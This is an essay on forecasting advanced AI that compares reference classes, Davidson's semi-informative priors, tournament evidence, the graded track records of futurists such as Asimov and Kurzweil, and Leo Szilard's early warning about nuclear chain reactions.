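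One reply in the wider discussion addressed the argument that AI reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should follow once computers match the human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had described machines as insect-like around 1990, and Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached roughly that level in the 1970s. If capable people keep forming the same impression decades apart, the impression is probably unreliable. Someone else answered that "insect-level" may only have meant "pretty dumb". Here a reference class helped to check one step in a causal argument, though it could not provide a date for human-level AI.

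### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The same discussion produced a better answer to the complaint about reference class tennis. Tournament forecasters seem to benefit from using reference classes, even though they have many to choose from for every question and no fixed rule for choosing.

The main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It was one of five teams in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, held from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. According to Kokotajlo, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Each year it named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters, and about 70% of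 them kept that status the following year.

The project also gave a randomly chosen group of forecasters about an hour of training, which improved their accuracy in all four years. The training covered comparison classes and base rates along with several other principles, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. To investigate this, the project asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because forecasters who look for comparison cases may also be more careful in other ways.

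Tetlock's earlier tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003, supports the same conclusion. Simple extrapolations of past trends beat the human experts, and formal statistical models did even better. Like Kahneman, Tetlock recommends starting with the base rate and then adjusting it.

The tournament questions were mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. Kokotajlo notes that such events seem somewhat predictable up to about two years ahead and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead. He concludes that the research doesn't directly show whether reference classes help with questions about advanced AI. It offers some indirect support, since people who were accurate on one kind of question tended to be accurate on others, which suggests a general skill.

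Another reason for caution is that someone who chooses a reference class for an AI catastrophe may never find out that the choice was bad. A tournament forecaster answers many questions and sees the results within months, so she will learn from her scores if she habitually chooses bad classes.

### Four classes for advanced AI

People have proposed at least four classes for advanced AI, and each has a different implication.

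Failed doomsday predictions are the comparison class that gives the most reason to dismiss warnings about AI, and histories of false alarms and technology panics add many examples to it. Even a class with no successes does not justify a probability of zero. After n failures, a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next case a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, so a hundred failed prophecies would leave about 1%. Many of the prophets also relied on scripture or revelation, so their record mainly shows that these are poor ways to predict a catastrophe. But it also shows how easily people come to believe that the end is near, which is a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of warnings about AI.

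*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. These changed society enormously, but Narayanan and Kapoor call them "normal" because the change took decades and people stayed in control of it. Developers have to turn a new method into useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had redesigned their factories around electric power. If AI follows this pattern, societies will have time to adapt.

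One objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI systems already do some of Anthropic's AI research, whereas electric motors did not design better electric motors. But engineers also need computers to design modern processors, and several decades of this did not produce an explosion, as a comment on *The Weak Inside View* points out. It is still unclear whether automating most of the work has a different effect from automating some of it, and we can't find out from the history of electricity.

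Comparing a new technology with Hanson's growth jumps suggests far faster change than comparing it with electricity. But only two of these jumps, farming and industry, are reasonably well documented, and Hanson describes the earlier ones as very speculative.

The most alarming class is cases where one species displaced another. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe, and many large animals died out when humans reached new continents. A fair version of the class would also include dogs, wheat and rats, which have thrived alongside us. No weaker species in these cases designed the stronger one, a difference that could make the outcome for AI better or worse. Hanson prefers to compare robots with groups of people who share an economy. Tall and short people trade and intermarry, while wars mostly occur between separate nations, so he expects robots well integrated into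 the economy to have little reason to wipe us out.

These classes conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the warning. Doomsday prophecies help us judge how far to trust predictions of harm. Electricity is evidence about how quickly a technology spreads, and the growth jumps are evidence about how large the change might be. The species comparison is the only one about living alongside something more capable than ourselves, but it resembles AI only loosely.

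A reader who can't decide between reference classes can take a weighted average of their estimates, but the result may depend mostly on the class she trusts least. Suppose she gives 90% of the weight to classes in which the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and 10% to a class in which it is 30%. The average is about 3.1%, and almost all of it comes from the 30% class. If she raised that class's weight to 20%, the average would nearly double.

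### A prior from seventy failed years

Tom Davidson tries to combine classes more systematically with a model in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. The model covers only the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It doesn't address whether AGI would be dangerous. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

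Laplace's rule is one way to forecast from so little information. It assumes that the chance of success is unknown but the same each year, and that every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the start. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). If the count starts in 1956, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

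Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, f. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year, after n failed years, is

1/(n + 1/f)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. To get the chance of success within the next m years, we multiply the chances of failure in each of those years and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

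m/(n + m + 1/f − 1)

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed years. If f is 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370, or 0.27%, and the chance over the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. If f is 1/2, the chances are 1.4% and about 12%.

After the seventy failures, the forecaster who started at 1/2 had to cut her estimate of the yearly chance of success from 50% to 1.4%, while the one who started at 1/300 only went from 0.33% to 0.27%. Someone who expects a project to take centuries is not surprised when it fails for seventy years. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is still far off. Anyone who uses this model and gives a very low probability must have thought from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

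The choice of f matters most, and Davidson used four reference classes to make it. The last column of the table applies his formula to the ten years after 2026.

| Class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50, with a conservative estimate of 1/300 | 0.3% to 7.8%, with a conservative estimate of 2.6% |
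| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4.0% |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. All of them were successes, and he tries to correct for this selection effect in his conservative estimate. The third class has only two members. The data on conjectures is the best, but he doubts that solving one is much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

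The starting date matters much less if each year is weighted by its technological progress. With f at 1/300, Davidson's probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 4.2%. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, adds thousands of failures and lowers the probability to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly in the ancient world, so an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one. Weighting the years accordingly raises the probability to about 3%.

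### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson's second version therefore counts each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as one trial. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before.

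AI research has grown faster than that. Davidson uses 11% a year, mainly because the number of published papers grew at about that rate. At 11%, each calendar year contains as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field. The 70 failed years then count as about 174, and the next ten years as about 25. With f at 1/300, the ten-year chance rises from 2.6% to about 5%. The increase is less than two and a half times because the past failures also count for more.

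The third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to date to train a single AI system. This requires a way to convert research effort into computing power. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for one image-recognition benchmark by a factor of 44 over seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson's central case treats one doubling of research as equal to five doublings of computing.

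He then had to guess how much companies would spend. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 was 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. He called the first assumption conservative, and he was right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Davidson also considered other starting dates and other ways of setting the first-trial chance. His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were then about 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers and 15% when counting computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found values from 1% to 18% plausible.

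One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the model, called the model useless because there was never a clear "first trial" with a sensible probability of producing AGI. Oddly, the model does make AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any later year. Davidson tested alternatives in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These give a very low chance of AGI in the early decades, but after about fifty years they agree with the simple model to within a factor of two, if both start with the same chance of success in the first century. The reader's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the model's estimate for 1957, but a weaker reason to distrust its estimates for the 2030s.

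A more serious limitation is that the model ignores what current systems can do, how fast they are improving and which problems remain. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission more likely makes them too low. Someone isolated since 1956 would not know that machines can now hold a conversation, prove theorems and do a quarter of one company's AI research. The 2.6% is therefore only a starting point, like the average height in Kahneman's example.

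### What makes a class worth using

A good class is one the forecaster chose before knowing what answer it would give. She can write down the rule for membership before counting any cases, or use a list that someone else compiled for another purpose. Davidson's set of conjectures fits this standard well, because the research group AI Impacts had gathered them without deliberately selecting for difficulty. His method as a whole fits it less well, because he says he picked his four classes for their usable numbers and sometimes adjusted the inputs when the resulting forecast seemed unreasonable. He is open about this, so readers can allow for it.

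The cases should also resemble the new one in whatever caused their outcomes. One way to check is to see whether the earlier cases in a class could have been used to predict a later one. Someone in 1700 who knew Hanson's figures for hunting and farming, and expected the next jump to resemble the last, would have predicted that growth would become 250 times faster, with output doubling every three or four years. It actually became 60 times faster, with output doubling every 15 years. That is a respectable result for such a crude method, and much better than assuming that growth would never change. But it is a single test, and whether AI belongs in the class depends on Hanson's separate argument that human labour is the scarcest input in the economy. That argument is about causes, so this outside view depends partly on an inside view.

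Finally, the class has to be large enough that one more case would not change the answer much. If s of n past cases had a given outcome, Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next case will have it as (s + 1)/(n + 2). If both of two past cases ended in disaster, the estimate for the next is 75%, and finding one more past case that ended well would lower it to 60%. If all of a hundred past cases ended in disaster, the same discovery would lower the estimate by less than one percentage point.

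The reference classes most similar to advanced AI tend to have only two or three members, while the largest classes are the least similar. A forecaster should therefore try several classes and report the whole range of answers. If a critic or someone giving a warning offers only one class, it is worth asking which others they considered and what those would have implied.

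## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

One large reference class for people who forecast AI decades ahead is everyone who has tried to predict technology that far in advance. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how good past thinkers were at this, and warned against looking only at those who became famous for getting something big right. Holden Karnofsky tried to answer him in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, so he had a stake in the result.

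People who have scored old forecasts report hit rates from under 5% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from how they graded.

### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted forecasts from people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked it up and took the names he found: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The firm Arb Research then excluded their fiction and collected about a third of their nonfiction, 475 files of books, essays and interviews. It extracted every prediction about technology it could find.

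Arb and its contractors graded each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous. They also recorded whether it concerned technology alone or its effects on the economy or culture, and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction scored 1 if the idea was already common knowledge, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, 4 if it was ahead of the trend or oddly detailed, and 5 if it was "prescient", with no trend to base it on.

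The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, and leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses.

| | All predictions | Technology alone | Effects on economy and culture | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) | 6% (1 of 17) |

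In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw satellites that would let friends reach each other without knowing each other's location, but also huge fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea. Heinlein wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

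Karnofsky called the record "fine". He found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, with a hit rate he puts closer to 35%. He expects today's AI forecasters to do better than novelists making casual guesses, because they use surveys, long reports and explicit probabilities. He thinks his claim about this century would be worth taking seriously even if they only matched Asimov. In *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Gavin Leech (2022) gave Arb's own verdict that the writers "weren’t great, but weren’t terrible either".

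Some of the hits are doubtful. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb scored this as correct, apparently because aircraft have autopilots. When a reader objected, Arb agreed to call it ambiguous, but the reader replied that it was simply a miss. One of Arb's data collectors conceded that most of the predictions were far vaguer than modern forecasting questions. Counting every ambiguous case and near miss as a miss would lower Asimov's accuracy to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%.

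This choice makes an even bigger difference in small samples. The annual State of AI Report graded ten of its predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The hit rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses, 40% if they are ignored and 70% if they count as hits.

The difficulty ratings are even less reliable. Arb lowered the difficulty rating of Clarke's satellite prediction to 3, which removed it from his difficult predictions, although Karnofsky thought it more impressive than any that remained. Difficult predictions should also fail more often than easy ones. Heinlein's did, but Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their difficult predictions than on their easy ones. The graders knew which predictions had come true, which may have made those predictions look easy, as in Fischhoff's experiments. It may also have led the graders to call a prediction "prescient"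 because it had come true.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer later used language models to repeat part of Arb's work. Given one newspaper article by Asimov, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade Arb had. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's generally harsher grades closer to Arb's, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. He didn't try to have the model rate the predictions' difficulty.

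### Much lower scores for famous futurists

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict in 2022. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written, so a prediction with two parts counted as right only if both parts came true. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% (on roughly the first half of one book) and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score.

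Luu blames the forecasters' methods. Most applied one or two big ideas to everything and knew little about the industries they discussed. Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that by 2005 people would have a huge number of them at home, although he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Kaku thought that the microprocessor would be obsolete by 2020 but that fibre optics would survive because they relied on quantum effects.

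Luu contrasted the futurists with people who knew their subject in depth. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions in 2004 and got about half right. In the 1990s, Microsoft executives predicted in internal memos that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. The memos were later released because of the legal case against the company. Luu didn't give them a percentage score because they set no clear dates, but they impressed him more than anything the futurists wrote.

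This is only weak evidence that expertise made the forecasters accurate. Luu says he picked the successful ones from memory, and people tend to remember those who were right. Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, which is harder to attribute to luck, but most of his forecasts looked only five to ten years ahead. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer also knew the industry, and he wrongly said that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share.

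Choosing whom to grade can bias a comparison in the other direction too. In the discussion *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, one participant was tempted to name the AI critic Gary Marcus, but admitted that this was only because they expected him to look bad.

### How Kurzweil scored both 86% and 7%

Kurzweil rates his own record far higher than Luu does. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning they would probably come true within a couple of years. Together these make up 86% of the total. He judged three to be wrong.

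Part of the gap arises because Luu and Kurzweil graded different lists. Luu took the 59 predictions he graded from a Wikipedia page, and many of them were for 2019, nine years after Kurzweil graded himself. But they also disagreed about predictions that appear on both lists.

Kurzweil predicted that computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards to thin books. He graded this essentially correct, citing e-book readers, a wrist computer and iPods not much larger than a credit card. Luu, working from Wikipedia's paraphrase, marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers had arrived.

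Kurzweil also predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translated between many pairs of languages. He conceded that nobody could buy one in June 2009, but he graded the prediction as essentially correct because a Spanish-English app came out that October. He also graded a separate prediction, about machines that translate speech for the listener, as fully correct, citing the same app. Luu graded a version of the telephone prediction that Wikipedia listed under the early 2000s, and marked it wrong because such translation was still basically hopeless in 2010.

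Kurzweil grades himself too generously here. A prediction that people will commonly use something should not count as correct because a few people have just started to. He defended another prediction, that displays would project images onto the eye, by saying that some such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. Luu objects that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so limited use ten years later can't count as foresight.

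Luu's rule can be too strict, though. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marked this wrong because of the "and". Genetic algorithms did remain a minor technique, but neural networks were by then the basis of most progress in AI. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* who had helped grade Kurzweil's earlier predictions wrote that people in 1999 would have dismissed this one. The commenter thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. For judging foresight about AI, the prediction about neural networks is probably more relevant than the one about computers in rings.

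Even the number of predictions depends on who counts them. Earlier in 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil had counted 108 predictions in the same book and scored himself at 94%. If a grader splits a sentence into clauses, each correct clause counts as a hit, but if the sentence is graded whole, one wrong clause can make it a miss. One reader who required every part to be right gave Kurzweil 10% to 20% on a set of predictions, more than half of which another grader had rated true or weakly true. The reader said the score would have been higher sentence by sentence.

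The more lenient grader was Stuart Armstrong, who also recruited volunteers. Karnofsky reports that they found about as many hits as misses for 2009, and almost three misses for every hit for 2019. Luu objects that the volunteers chose which predictions to skip, so their vote totals are a poor measure of how many predictions came true. When he averaged the votes on each of the 105 predictions for 2019, only 3% of the predictions rounded to "true", compared with 12% of the votes. But averages move towards the middle when people disagree, and the share that rounded to "false" was also lower, at about 30%, compared with 52% of the votes.

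Another futurist has, like Kurzweil, reported high marks from self-grading. In *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, the futurist describes grading in-house forecasts from the 1990s as 66% correct and 22% essentially correct, for a total of 88%, slightly more than Kurzweil's 86%.

### Does more effort help?

Karnofsky trusts today's AI forecasts partly because of the work behind them. *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, offers a rough check on whether such work makes forecasts more accurate. It drew on five years of research at the Hudson Institute and listed 100 technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century.

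Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) describes how Richard Albright checked a list of forecasts from that book in 2002. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and cheap worldwide communication. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

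The three novelists together got 44% of their predictions right. The comparison is rough because nobody knows which set of predictions was harder, but it provides no evidence that five years of research improved accuracy.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. This could mean only that they thought most of the items had a good chance, but Muehlhauser pointed to a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range covers probabilities from 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more than 83% likely. Someone who assigned a 90% probability to each of 100 predictions and got 45 right would have a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by assigning 50% to each.

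Karnofsky thinks that people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and look foolish only because they present them with great confidence. If so, forecasters could fix most of the problem by giving such predictions a 45% probability instead of 90%.

Luu doubts that attaching probabilities has fixed the problem. His example is Bio Anchors, a model Karnofsky relied on, which estimates when transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) will arrive. According to Luu, the model's probability of transformative AI is 34% if computing stops getting cheaper after 2025 and 88% if it becomes free. The result therefore depends heavily on future hardware prices, and he says the estimate of those prices had no basis and came from someone without deep expertise in hardware. He would trust an honest guess at least as much. Luu has a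 point about false precision, but with a model, critics can at least see which number to challenge.

### What a hit rate means when nobody knows the difficulty

A 45% hit rate would be excellent for predictions that informed people at the time gave a 10% chance, but poor for predictions they gave an 80% chance. Forecasters can also raise their hit rate by adding safe predictions. Suppose someone makes 20 bold predictions and gets 4 right, a hit rate of 20%. If she adds 30 safe predictions and gets 27 of them right, her hit rate rises to 62%, even though her bold predictions are no better.

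Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that there would be no time travel. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by taking the other side when people made rash claims. His record is a good reason to listen when he bets against something, but betting against rash claims would never produce an early warning.

Predictions can also seem harder in hindsight than they were at the time. Admirers credit Kurzweil with foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks every day, but IEEE Spectrum points out that the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

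Muehlhauser wanted a fairer test, and in 2019 he reported on his search for one in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* He found that old forecasts teach surprisingly little, for seven reasons:

- Many are too vague to judge. One from 1964 said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988.
- Even for precise forecasts, the data needed to check them may be missing.
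- Forecasters rarely gave probabilities.
- There is usually no simple method or poll from the time to compare them with, so nobody can tell how hard they were.
- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check.
- Few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others.
- Modern forecasters ask different questions and use different methods, so the old results may not apply to them.

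Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study, with a target of at least 400 old forecasts. Its grading created a new problem because the graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978 someone forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which seems close, but the graders counted the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

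Forecasters can avoid some of these problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks attached "no earlier than" or "by" dates to the predictions he published in January 2018, and he publicly grades them as the dates arrive.

Tetlock's earlier tournament avoided most of these problems, but it covered shorter periods. According to figures that Open Philanthropy reproduces, experts' probabilities differed from the true frequencies by about 15 percentage points for questions one or two years ahead and about 16 points for longer questions, mostly three to five years ahead. Their forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13% at the longer. Because accuracy was modest to begin with and declined slowly, these results don't justify assuming that all foresight disappears after five years, but they also can't show how much is left after thirty.

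### What becomes possible, when, and with what effects

All three writers Arb assessed were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect society. Together they were right on 51% of their predictions about capabilities and 35% of those about social effects. Some of this gap may reflect how vague or ambitious the predictions were, but predictions about effects are also harder because they usually require the technology to arrive and people to respond to it as expected. Dixon, for example, correctly predicted that telephone lines would get cheaper but was wrong about what households would do as a result.

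Arb's figures are little help in judging timing, because most of the predictions had no clear date. For these, Arb used the average horizon of the writer's dated predictions. Kurzweil gave dates, but they were often too early. For example, people started using translation apps in ordinary conversation several years after 2009, the date he predicted.

Kurzweil thinks that it should hardly matter if a forecast is off by a few years. In 2002 he bet the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by convincing human judges that it is a person. He asks whose vision would be correct if a computer passed in 2033, given that Kapor seems to think it would take centuries, if it ever happened. Kapor would deserve to win the bet, but Kurzweil would have been closer to the truth about what was possible. However, Kurzweil took up forecasting because he had noticed that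 most inventions fail through bad timing, and by that standard being a few years early is a serious mistake.

A warning of harm is a prediction about effects, and Arb's writers did worst on predictions of that kind. Luu also looked briefly at pessimists and found them no more accurate than optimists. For example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

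People who expect a technology to be harmless are also predicting its effects, and they can be just as wrong. Several of the futurists Luu graded looked forward to goods reaching factories and shops exactly when needed. None mentioned that such a system would be fragile, as many industries discovered when the pandemic began in 2020.

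## What became of past warnings about new technologies

Clarke and Kurzweil mostly published their forecasts and moved on, but the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard spent years trying to get people to act on his. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, the process that makes one practical. People who worry about advanced AI sometimes cite him as someone who saw a dangerous technology coming and reduced the danger.

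The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the dangers of AI, asked the researcher Katja Grace to check this story. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings, which confirmed only part of the story. MIRI deserves credit for publishing them, because it gives early warnings itself and would naturally like to hear that an earlier one succeeded.

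### What Szilard foresaw

In 1932 Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells had written in 1913. In the book, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. Szilard was impressed but regarded it only as fiction.

Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* what changed his mind. He had fled to London when Hitler came to power, and in September 1933 he read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist. Rutherford had said that anyone who expected to get industrial power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard was still thinking about this when he stopped at a red light. As he crossed the street, it occurred to him that some element might emit two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. In a large enough lump of that element, one reaction would lead to two, then four,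 then eight. About eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

He didn't know which element would do this, or whether any would. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed able to break apart because physicists were using an incorrect figure for the mass of helium. He then proposed testing all 92 elements, but could not interest other physicists. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him that he might get money for such fantastic ideas in Russia, but not in England.

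Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in the spring of 1934. MIRI credits him with foreseeing that chain reactions could work, that a bomb based on one could be thousands of times as powerful as existing bombs, and that such weapons could matter in the conflict with Germany. He was right on all three points, eleven years before the first atomic bomb.

The details of his plan were much less accurate. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that the patent described reactions that would have released little or no energy, some of which depended on unstable clusters of neutrons. An early version mentioned uranium, but only as one example of an element that might break down and release energy. Szilard planned to start his experiments with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. Like almost everyone else, he did not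 expect fission, in which a nucleus splits into two large pieces. By 1935, Enrico Fermi had been bombarding uranium with neutrons without realising that he was splitting it.

Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and thinks that nobody had a good reason in 1934 to believe his idea would work. Szilard was right that the technology was possible but wrong about how to achieve it. His claim was also conditional, since it depended on whether a suitable element existed. The physicists who turned him down were probably reasonable to think that none did.

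When news of fission arrived in early 1939, Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, so he saw almost at once that fission might produce one and knew which measurement would settle the question. The most realistic benefit of an early warning whose details are wrong may be that the person who gave it can recognise the missing piece sooner than others.

Szilard's memoir also suggests that he was unusually alert to danger in general. He moved his savings out of Germany in 1930, kept two packed suitcases in his room when Hitler took office, and took a nearly empty train to Vienna. The next day the same train was overcrowded, and the Nazis stopped it at the border to question everyone on board. He concluded that to succeed, "you just have to be one day earlier than most people". He dictated these memories around 1960, so hindsight may have made him sound more certain than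 he was. Wellerstein doubts that Szilard was as worried about Germany in 1934 as he was in 1939. But hindsight is less likely to distort a memory of moving money or leaving the country than a memory of how probable a danger seemed.

### What Szilard achieved

Szilard tried three ways of reducing the danger. He began with the patent, which he assigned to the British Admiralty. He later said assigning it was the only way to keep it from becoming public. Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted to attract official interest and funding. MIRI finds his intention unclear and concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

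In 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing research on chain reactions. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. He published a measurement of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the accepted figure is now about 2.5) and wrote that a chain reaction seemed possible. According to MIRI, his paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

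The campaign still persuaded physicists to start reviewing papers for security risks before publication, a system that later developed into the wartime secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, at least in expectation. But the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons, so any delay may not have mattered.

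His best-known action was the letter to President Roosevelt that he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign in August 1939. Physics World gives the usual account that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace and Wellerstein both reject that account. Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee to fund experiments, and by about 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

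British scientists had meanwhile concluded that the United States could build an atomic bomb fairly easily. They sent a report, but the chairman of the American committee did not pass it on. A British emissary came to find out what had happened and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research, that the scientists were right. Bush took over the work from the committee, and by late 1942 it had become a programme to produce bombs. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later if Szilard and Einstein had never written, though he admits that this is speculative and that his view is stronger than most historians'.

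In 1939 Szilard most feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. The United States built the bomb instead and used it against Japan over Szilard's opposition. During the war he, Bush and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr also worried about a nuclear arms race, and they were right. Wellerstein says that here they "truly were visionary". Bush urged the government to place the bomb under international control before other countries had one. The idea was popular at first, even among military men, but they abandoned it as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

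So Szilard had early insight, but his is a poor example of an early warning that reduced a danger. We also can't use his case to estimate how often such warnings are right, because Grace studied him for having been right. When she asked Wellerstein for other cases in which someone had foreseen a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it, he could offer only that people at the end of the war had expected nuclear-tipped rockets and hydrogen bombs, and they had mostly responded by investing in those weapons.

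### Do experts miss breakthroughs until the last moment?

Rutherford's mistake is now part of a wider argument about how much to trust experts who say that a technology is far away. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists working on them. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly warned against relying on experts' confident dismissals. Both used Rutherford, Fermi and the aircraft pioneer Wilbur Wright as examples. A critique also published in 2020 accepted much of their conclusion, but argued that the examples supported it less clearly than Yudkowsky and Ord implied.

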